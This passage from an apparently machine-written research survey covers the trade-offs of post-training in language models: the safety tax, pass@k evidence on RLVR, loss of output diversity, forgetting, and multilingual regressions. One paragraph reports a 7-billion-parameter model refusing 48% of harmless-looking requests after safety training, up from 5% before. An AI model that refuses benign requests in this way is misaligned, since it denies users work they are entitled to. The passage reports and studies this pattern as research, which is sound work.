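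The amount of safety data doesn't explain the difference from Huang and colleagues' results. The three smaller models in *SAVeR²* were trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and Huang and colleagues used 1,000. The content of the data probably matters more. A short, fixed thought before every refusal could teach a model to stop thinking early on other questions too. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

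The training method also matters. Huang and colleagues updated all the weights with SFT and included no mathematics or code to protect the model's reasoning. Their learning rate was also ten times the one Lambert and colleagues used for SFT on their 8-billion-parameter model, although such rates aren't directly comparable between training setups. When Sun, Liu and colleagues used ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward, the three smaller models lost between 0.9 and 3.8 points. Their full method did better, but most of the improvement from a 31-point loss to no loss was already present with ordinary GRPO.

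*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the available remedies still left a slight loss. Newer results are better on average accuracy, but safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless requests that look harmful. It refused 5% of them before safety training and 48% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. The model with the near-zero reasoning loss appears to be the one that refused 48%, since the safety scores are the same.

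### Is the alignment tax negative?

Some safety researchers argue that alignment can have a negative tax, meaning that it improves performance. They point out that the leading laboratories all adopted RLHF, probably because customers wanted models that follow instructions rather than out of fear of a catastrophe. If researchers found stronger methods that improve both safety and performance, even developers with no interest in safety would have to use them to stay competitive.

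Critics reply that even if a model becomes more useful on average, making it safe can still leave it less useful than it would otherwise be. Suppose a base model scores 70, training it to be helpful raises the score to 85, and training it to be both helpful and safe raises it to 82. The safe model scores 12 points above the base model but three points below the unsafe model, which a developer could build instead. For advanced AI, these critics care about how much harder it is to build a safe system than a dangerous one. A method that makes both easier to build could leave that gap unchanged, or even widen it.

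Supporters accept that an average gain doesn't make safe systems easier to build than unsafe ones. They place their hope in methods that make safety inseparable from the added ability. RLHF is a poor example, because a developer can ask raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. The preference training in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 is also a poor example, because it mainly improved chat, mathematics and reasoning, and safety scores fell in Tülu 3.

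Ai2's trial runs for *Olmo 3* come closer to the comparison the critics want. To design its SFT data, Ai2 trained test models on 100,000 examples, with and without up to 100,000 extra safety examples. In the trials for the Think model, the extra data raised the average of nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9, though nearly all of the gain came from AlpacaEval. In the trials for the Instruct model, the extra data lowered the average of eight tests from 29.0 to 27.0, and HumanEval+ fell from 23.2 to 14.0. The drop in HumanEval+ may have little to do with safety, because adding instruction-following examples lowered the same score to 14.6.

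## Does post-training add ability or trade variety for reliability?

Post-training could raise a model's score by teaching it to solve new kinds of problems, or through elicitation, which means getting it to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If elicitation explains most of the gains, the progress attributed to post-training partly reflects how researchers tested base models, usually with one attempt at each problem. Raising the probability of a model's most likely solutions also leaves less for the others, so post-training may reduce variety in a way that a single attempt can't show.

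### Counting more than one attempt

The usual way to separate reach from reliability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number of correct ones, c. They then estimate:

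pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The score for a test is the average of these estimates over its problems.

Suppose a base model solves every problem 10% of the time, while a tuned version solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 10% and the tuned model 45%. The base model scores higher from the seventh attempt on, and with 64 attempts it reaches 99.9% while the tuned model reaches 50%. The tuned model is therefore better for someone who needs a single answer, and the base model is better for someone who can make 64 attempts and check the answers automatically.

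### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR on mathematics. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The results were similar for programming and for mathematics with images, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

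The base models had no solved examples in their prompts, so the comparison was if anything unfair to them.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its scores on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
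|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3 more points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4. Pass@1 on the training problems rose by another 16 points in that later period, so much of the later improvement was on problems the model had already seen. Because pass@1 was still rising, a developer who tracked only that metric would have had no reason to stop training.

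Lists of the solved problems include few that only the trained model solved. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In an extract of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

This is partly because, in RLVR, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight answers has only a 3% chance of including a correct one. The model solves easier problems much more often, and training on them shifts probability towards the approaches that worked there.

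Two obvious fixes didn't solve the problem. The first was to raise the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse than the base model. The second was to add a small KL penalty, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

The crossover doesn't always happen. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, the 52-billion-parameter coding model trained with RLHF stayed ahead of its earlier version through 100 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. SFT on a stronger model's work can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve, and the dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning without such help.

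### Lucky answers

Some of the base models' late successes could be luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer within 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model that Yue and colleagues had also tested. On final answers alone, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, and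 RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues offer an explanation for why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time, and the model produces each half the time. The average reward is 0.6, so correct reasoning earns 0.3 more than average and flawed reasoning 0.3 less. Training then favors correct reasoning, even though no one checks the reasoning itself. But it also rewards flawed reasoning whenever the answer is right. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

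Luck can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. They also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are tiny, but Wen and colleagues' evidence has its own weakness. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skipped steps could lose credit for a sound idea.

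### Longer training and wider sampling

Another reply is that the RLVR runs were too short or too narrow. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, argued that thousands of training steps can expand the range of problems a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers saw new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, blame the loss on sampling too few answers. When a batch of answers earns good rewards, the update makes the correct answers in it more likely and all other answers less likely, including correct ones that the model didn't sample. An approach that has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer is absent from 85% of groups of 16 answers, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation of their theory, very large groups kept correct options from losing any probability.

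They then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stalled after 3,000 steps of ProRL training with groups of 16. Switching to groups of 512 raised its mathematics score from 61.7 to 63.0 and its programming score from 52.0 to 54.2, compared with 62.0 and 52.7 when training continued with groups of 16. The larger groups helped, but the statistical comparison between the methods used pass@1, so it doesn't show that the model could solve problems it previously couldn't. When Yue and colleagues increased their groups from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

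Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a much larger effect from a small amount of teaching in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts or, for easier problems, in 32. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems and then ran GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied ideas that the models had failed to find, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' account better than the paper's title suggests.

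### Learning to combine skills

With ordinary mathematics problems, no one knows exactly what a base model learned in pretraining. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control what the model knows.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded it only for reaching the correct final result. The model learned to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct answers helped at first, but the gains leveled off. In *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, models had learned two functions separately but had never seen one applied to the output of the other. Reinforcement learning taught them to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. The paper concludes that models can gain "genuinely new skills"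 by composing old ones.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports contrary evidence. After reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed problems that required combining two. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. The training data may explain the disagreement, because the OMEGA models never earned a reward for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks did improve the individual skills.

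In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked at what changes inside the answers. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a form of arithmetic in which the numbers 0 to 10 had scrambled names. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type, or backwards, which suits the second.

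After supervised fine-tuning on short problems, models scored about 80% whether they knew the forward method, the backward method, or both. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model that knew both exceeded 95%. Its improvement came more from learning which method to use for each problem than from carrying out the methods more accurately. No model invented a method it hadn't been taught.

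This experiment also suggests that less variety isn't always a loss. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model used it about 90% of the time and still solved nearly everything. Judging by how often the model used each method, forward reasoning would have seemed to be crowding out the other, when the model had only learned to match the method to the problem.

### Two attempts to reconcile the results

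In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. If the model sometimes solves a whole problem, training can make it succeed more often. If it can do each step but never combines them, it needs help to produce its first successes. If it can't do one of the steps, it needs new training data.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Some versions then received 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations, and every version went through the same reinforcement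 learning.

| Model and number of combined examples | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, none | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 300 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by as much as 50 points, so it doesn't always narrow what a model can solve. But it needed some initial successes to learn from. Even Gemma, which looks like an exception, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began, and that was apparently enough.

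The experiment supports the claim that early successes matter more than it supports the rest of the theory. Some models that had seen the adding operation only inside combinations could use it there but scored close to zero when asked to perform it alone. Testing the parts separately can therefore miss skills a model has. Qu acknowledges that the results don't yet show that measuring individual skills works better than measuring pass@k.

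Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer definitions rather than experiments. They call the behaviors that a model can produce within a practical budget its "accessible support". Training that changes the probabilities of those behaviors is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within reach is creation. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they start from a known formula for the ideal result:

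q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, q(y) is its probability after training, R(y) is the reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, but a rare answer can suddenly become common. Suppose a correct answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, a wrong one starts with 50%, and only the correct one earns a reward of 1. The correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one when β is below about 0.16. DeepSeek used 0.001 to train R1-Zero, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 0.05. With penalties this weak, the main obstacle is that training may never sample the correct answer, a possibility the formula leaves out.

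Li and Liu's distinction between creating and eliciting ability is useful, but it depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. An answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach with 100 attempts but within reach with a million, so the same training run would count as creation under the first limit and elicitation under the second. Much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning "really" adds ability is about how many attempts to allow the base model.

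In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) tracked the gap between pass@16 and pass@1 while pretraining a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The gap shrank late in pretraining, and the gains from post-training shrank at about the same time. This is consistent with post-training mostly drawing on solutions the model can already find, although the two trends could also share another cause.

### What new proofs can settle

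In 2026, AI systems proved several long-open mathematical conjectures, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimization problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

Results like this rule out the idea that such systems can only repeat solutions from their training data, but they don't show which stage of training made the proofs possible. The elicitation view requires only that the base model had some small chance of writing a solution, even if it had never seen one. To test that, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts as the finished system.

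Even that test might mean little for long proofs. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If post-training raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, so training only made the steps more reliable, but over a long proof that can amount to adding a new ability.

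Proof-checking software also makes variety more valuable in mathematics, because one correct attempt among thousands is enough. A model that has lost its rarer approaches could be worse at this kind of search, even if it is better at ordinary problems.

### Variety where there is no right answer

Variety helps a model find the answer to a mathematics problem, but when people ask for a story, a slogan or a list of research ideas, variety is part of what they want.

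*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B. The RLHF versions did better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on summaries of Reddit posts. But when the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, the RLHF answers were much more alike than the SFT answers. Since both kinds of model started from the same pretrained model, this is good evidence that RLHF itself reduced variety.

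West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared aligned models with base models. When asked for random numbers, aligned models favored 7. In rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses, they became almost fully predictable in some situations. Their creative writing was more pleasant than the base models' but less original. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks, so this is one of the clearest cases of an alignment tax that ordinary benchmark scores don't show.

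Finished models also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a large one centered on time as a river and a smaller one on time as a weaver. This comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because developers also use similar pretraining data and sometimes train on other models' output.

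One explanation for the loss of variety, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue for in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), is that human raters tend to prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Even a mild preference of this kind could greatly reduce variety. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability, ideal reinforcement learning raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the power is 3. If "time is a river" was originally four times as likely as an equally good metaphor, it becomes 64 times as likely as that metaphor after training.

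RLVR narrows models without any raters, so raters' taste can't be the whole explanation. In the ideal formula, two answers with the same reward keep their original proportions. But real training uses small samples, so an answer that happens to appear more often gets reinforced more often.

The simplest way to restore variety is to raise the sampling temperature, but this also makes errors more likely. Zhang and colleagues instead prompted the model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was with direct prompts. The result suggests that much of the variety is still in the model after post-training and that direct prompts fail to bring it out.

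Developers can also change the preference data. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each prompt, then used a rare but good one as the preferred answer and a common but poor one as the rejected answer. Stories became 74.6% more diverse, and judges liked the answers about as often as those from standard training.

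## Which skills still get worse?

A loss of variety affects nearly everything a model writes, while other losses affect particular skills. An average score can hide these skill-specific losses completely. If training makes a model forget the answers to 10% of a test's questions and teaches it the answers to a different 10%, its score stays the same.

### Counting the answers that flip

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for hidden losses by comparing nearly 30 pairs of models question by question, before and after a stage of training. They used two measures:

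forgetting = share of questions answered correctly before training and wrongly after it

backward transfer = share of questions answered wrongly before training and correctly after it

The change in the score is backward transfer minus forgetting.

Multiple-choice tests complicate this, because a model can guess correctly before training and wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among k options. They then subtract the flips they would expect from luck:

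expected lucky flips = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Suppose a model's accuracy, a, on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of its answers change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right. Random guesses among four options fail three times for every success, so if the model got 20% of questions wrong before training, it probably got another 6.7% right by luck. It gets 30% wrong after training, so 30% of those lucky answers, or 2% of all questions, would be expected to change from right to wrong by chance. The same share would be expected to change from wrong to right. Subtracting 2 points from each leaves 13% forgetting and 3% backward transfer, and the net loss is still 10 points. This correction is too small if the model can rule out some of the options, because its guesses then succeed more often than random ones.

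The table shows the corrected results for two base models, each post-trained in two ways. The Instruct versions are general chat models, while QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B were trained to write out long reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of questions forgotten, then the percentage gained.

| Subject | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | QwQ-32B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
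| Mathematics, written answers | 3.9 / 18.6 | 1.1 / 54.8 | 1.6 / 11.8 | 0.6 / 49.2 |
| Logic | 4.6 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 10.9 / 17.0 | 4.8 / 28.9 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 / 9.5 | 2.2 / 13.8 | 5.9 / 15.1 | 6.4 / 19.3 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 / 4.6 | 3.1 / 6.3 | 7.6 / 9.8 | 9.4 / 10.3 |
| Knowledge | 15.3 / 7.7 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 11.7 / 10.8 |
| Culture | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 29.0 / 2.8 |
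| All subjects | 6.7 / 8.2 | 5.4 / 10.3 | 10.8 / 11.4 | 9.3 / 15.4 |

All four models gained more than they lost overall, with the largest gains in mathematics and logic. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a net gain of only 0.6 points, even though more than a fifth of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The labels "culture" and "knowledge" are misleading, so the losses in those categories may be less serious than they look. The culture category has only two tasks, judging whether sentences about sports are plausible and recommending films. The knowledge category includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The liberal arts category, which covers 19 subjects such as history, law and geography, is a better test of what a model knows about the world, and its losses and gains were roughly equal.

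The post-trained models may also still know some of the answers they seem to have forgotten. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models solved examples but tested the post-trained models without any. The examples could have shown a base model, for instance, what makes one film a good match for another. Apparent forgetting rose sharply when the researchers tested coding models without examples, so prompts do affect the results. The difference in prompts can also inflate the measured gains. On MMLU, which supplies most of the science questions, the base models answered immediately while the post-trained models reasoned first.

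Results varied more when developers trained chat models further in reasoning. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a small set of problems, forgot 2.6% and gained 6.2%. Models trained heavily on a narrow subject forgot much more. OpenCodeReasoning-7B, trained on code, forgot 17.7% and gained 6.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter OpenMath2 forgot 28.8% and gained 4.2%.

Some of these failures are formatting errors. The coding models sometimes put their answers inside Python code, or gave a number when the question asked for an option's letter. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to find such answers, which reduced the most extreme losses but did not change the general pattern. A user who asked a coding model a history question would still sometimes get an oddly formatted reply.

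Models trained on a broader mixture of data tended to forget less. Forgetting did not differ systematically between SFT and reinforcement learning, although controlled experiments such as *RL's Razor* did find a difference. The released models also differed in their data and starting points, which could have hidden an effect of the training method.

Averaging the weights from before and after training did not reliably restore lost skills. Harmon and colleagues tried it on three 7-billion-parameter models. One improved slightly, OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases until it hit the length limit, and Qwen2.5-Coder became worse than either of the models averaged to make it.

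The likely reason is how far training had moved the weights. It changed them by 1.8% of their original size in the model that improved, just over 20% in OpenThinker3 and 87% in Qwen2.5-Coder. Lin and colleagues had more success with averaging after RLHF, perhaps because RLHF had changed their models much less.

### Habits, robustness and long conversations

Right and wrong answers cover only part of what people want from an assistant. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, therefore combined 28 benchmarks into a broader test. As well as knowledge and reasoning, it measures:

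- robustness, such as whether a model copes with a reworded question or another language
- default behavior, such as how long its answers are and when it refuses
- execution, such as whether it uses tools correctly, cites the right source and keeps to earlier instructions later in a conversation.

The study took seven chat models with between 4 billion and 80 billion parameters and trained them further on general data mixed with either legal or medical data. It reports each result as a percentage change from the starting model, so a fall from 50 to 45 is a 10% loss.

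After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its score for multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed the drop.

SFT did by far the most damage. Under matched conditions, it lowered scores by an average of 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for DPO. On the legal data, SFT lowered the Llama models' scores for multilingual robustness by 29.4%, for keeping track of a conversation by 16.6% and for following instructions by 13.5%. The Gemma models kept their multilingual skills but included 18.5% less of the relevant information in their answers. The Qwen models were more stable on most measures.

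Running DPO after SFT restored some of these skills. The Llama models' loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and their coverage of relevant information went from 14.1% below the starting point to 4.8% above it. Such a large recovery suggests that SFT had mostly changed the models' habits. But DPO without SFT lowered multilingual robustness by about 9% in some models and made the Llama models 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

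This is good evidence that preference training isn't always the stage that does the harm. It is weaker evidence of how the leading laboratories' own SFT affects a base model, because Thede and colleagues started with finished chat models, so their SFT replaced habits that the original developers had already refined. The legal subject matter probably didn't cause the harm, since training on Tülu 3's general-purpose data was no safer overall.

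Users would notice many of these changes but might not dislike all of them. Answers from the Llama and Gemma models became more than a third shorter, which some people would prefer. The Gemma models also became 55% less likely to attempt a task when the prompt left out necessary information. Refusing could annoy users, but it could also be better than making something up.

Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot less. In the Qwen2.5 Instruct series, for example, forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. Thede and colleagues, however, found no consistent effect of size.

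The studies conflict less than they seem to. In Harmon and colleagues' knowledge category, the trend reversed, with forgetting rising from 6.8% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.3% in the largest. Some losses that Thede and colleagues measured, such as citing the wrong source, were worse in small models. Thede and colleagues also gave every model the same additional training, while Harmon and colleagues mostly compared finished releases, whose developers could have adjusted the training to suit each size. Overall, a larger model seems to offer some protection, but not for every skill.

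### Better at mathematics, worse at reading Hindi

Thede and colleagues found that training on law and medicine caused multilingual losses. Training that mainly rewards mathematics and tool use can lead to a similar loss. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model built at the company Gnani.AI for English and eight Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. After SFT, they used GRPO to train a version for release, with rewards for mathematics, correctly structured data, workplace tool use and multiple-choice questions. The language of the model's answers did not directly affect the reward.

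The model's score on MATH rose from 48.69 to 84.76, but its F1 score on XQuAD-Indic fell from 36.51 to 17.19. XQuAD is a translated version of SQuAD, and both test whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage. GPT-3's largest loss after RLHF was in the same basic skill. On the English version of XQuAD, the model improved by 11.71 points.

The model got worse mainly at writing out an answer found in an Indian-language passage. It improved at translating English into Indian languages and at multiple-choice tests written in them, so it hadn't simply lost those languages.

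One explanation is that the model switched to English. Raj and colleagues report that the share of XQuAD-Indic answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A correct answer in English shares no words with the expected answer in Tamil, so the model could have understood the passage and still scored close to zero. Users would notice the switch immediately, but the model's reading skill might be intact.

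However, the evidence for this explanation is inconsistent. A separate scoring of the same model gave almost the same F1 score and recorded 80% of the answers as mostly in Indian scripts, but according to the accompanying note, that share was not measured. If the 80% figure is right, the model usually answered in the expected language but got the answer wrong.

The training may have encouraged English without anyone intending it. When the model answered the same prompt in both Latin and non-Latin scripts, the Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more reward on average. Most of the difference came from structured data and workplace tools, where a good answer can consist largely of English field names and commands. But the English answers may also have been better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that they earned more reward because of their language.

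### What the 36 points were made of

The gain on MATH is less impressive than it looks. The test expects the final answer inside a box, a piece of markup that makes it easy for a program to find. Before reinforcement learning, the model boxed 55.2% of its answers, and 91.1% of those were correct. Afterwards it boxed 91.6%, and 92.6% of those were correct. Raj and colleagues split the gain accordingly:

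gain from boxing more answers = (0.916 − 0.552) × 91.1 ≈ 33 points

gain from more accurate boxed answers = 0.916 × (92.6 − 91.1) ≈ 1.4 points

More frequent boxing accounts for about 95% of a total gain of 34.8 points. (The total differs slightly from 36.07 because it weights every question equally, while the headline score averages seven subjects.)

The model's results on harder problems suggest that it could already solve many of the MATH problems before reinforcement learning. At that stage it scored 72.9% on the AIME 2025 competition, far above its 48.7% on the generally easier MATH, and reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by only 1.5 points. The unboxed MATH answers don't prove this on their own, because they may have been wrong.

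### Losing the skill again and getting it back

Raj and colleagues also trained a sibling model from the same SFT checkpoint. They added instruction-following tasks in Indian languages and a bonus of up to 0.3 reward points for writing the final answer in the right script, though the model could still reason in English. They later trained the sibling against a judge, a language model that had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Finally, they tried to undo the damage from that stage with distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities for each next token.

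| Model | Starting point | XQuAD-Indic (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | 36.5 |
| Released model | SFT checkpoint | 17.2 |
| Sibling model | SFT checkpoint | 50.4 |
| Sibling after judge training | Sibling model | 17.7 |
| After distillation | Judge-trained sibling | 47.1 |

The sibling model scored higher than the SFT checkpoint on reading Indian-language passages, and its 86.8 on MATH was 2 points above the released model. But it scored lower than the released model by about 13 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, 14 on MMLU-Pro and 9 on AIME 2025. The researchers changed several parts of the training at once, so they can't say which change restored the reading score or which caused the lower scores on the other three tests.

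Training against the judge erased the improvement within 20 steps. This is the closest modern parallel to what happened to GPT-3, because in both cases the reward came from a model of people's preferences and the score for finding answers in a passage collapsed. The judge could see the whole answer, so the reward did cover this kind of task. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge favored fuller answers over short phrases, but they didn't test this.

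Longer answers explain only part of the fall in F1. Even under a more lenient rule that accepted the expected phrase anywhere in a longer answer, the judge-trained model scored only 1.9%, while the earlier sibling had scored 32% under a stricter rule. The judge-trained model did get about 4 points better at following instructions based on a supplied Indian-language text. Someone who wanted an explanation might have preferred it, but it would have been much worse for finding an exact name or date in a document.

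The distillation used the sibling from before judge training as the teacher. After 20 steps and about 2,560 practice answers, the F1 score was back to 47.1. The quick recovery suggests that judge training had not destroyed the skill, although the teacher was demonstrating the missing behavior directly. The result comes from one run and one benchmark.

### Predicting ordinary text

Post-training also consistently makes models worse at the task of pretraining itself, predicting ordinary text. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured this through text compression. A compression program can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so a model that predicts text better makes the file smaller. The ideal length of a token's code is:

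bits = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 1/4 takes two bits.

Yuan and colleagues combine how well a model compresses text and how much computation it uses into a single score. On a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, the base version of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, scored 0.17628 and the chat version 0.15995. Their formula implies that the average number of bits needed to encode a token rose from 2.61 to 3.20, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 16% to 11%. Llama 3.2 3B, a base model less than a tenth of the size, averages 3.08 bits on tokens that cover almost the same amount of text.

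Yuan and colleagues found larger losses in the latest models and attribute them to more advanced reinforcement learning. The comparison between base and chat models can't confirm this because it also includes the effect of SFT. Adding instruction data to pretraining made almost no difference to Seed-OSS, so exposure to such data is not enough to cause the loss.

PPO-ptx directly rewarded this skill in 2022. Its decline doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge, because the measure also heavily penalizes overconfidence in wrong predictions. Chatbot users would be unlikely to notice the decline. It matters more to people who use the probabilities themselves to compress files or study how people read.

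### Predicting what people do

Readers tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so psychologists can use a language model's word probabilities to predict reading times. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which base models predicted reading times better than their instruction-tuned versions. They then tested whether the same holds for human behavior more generally.

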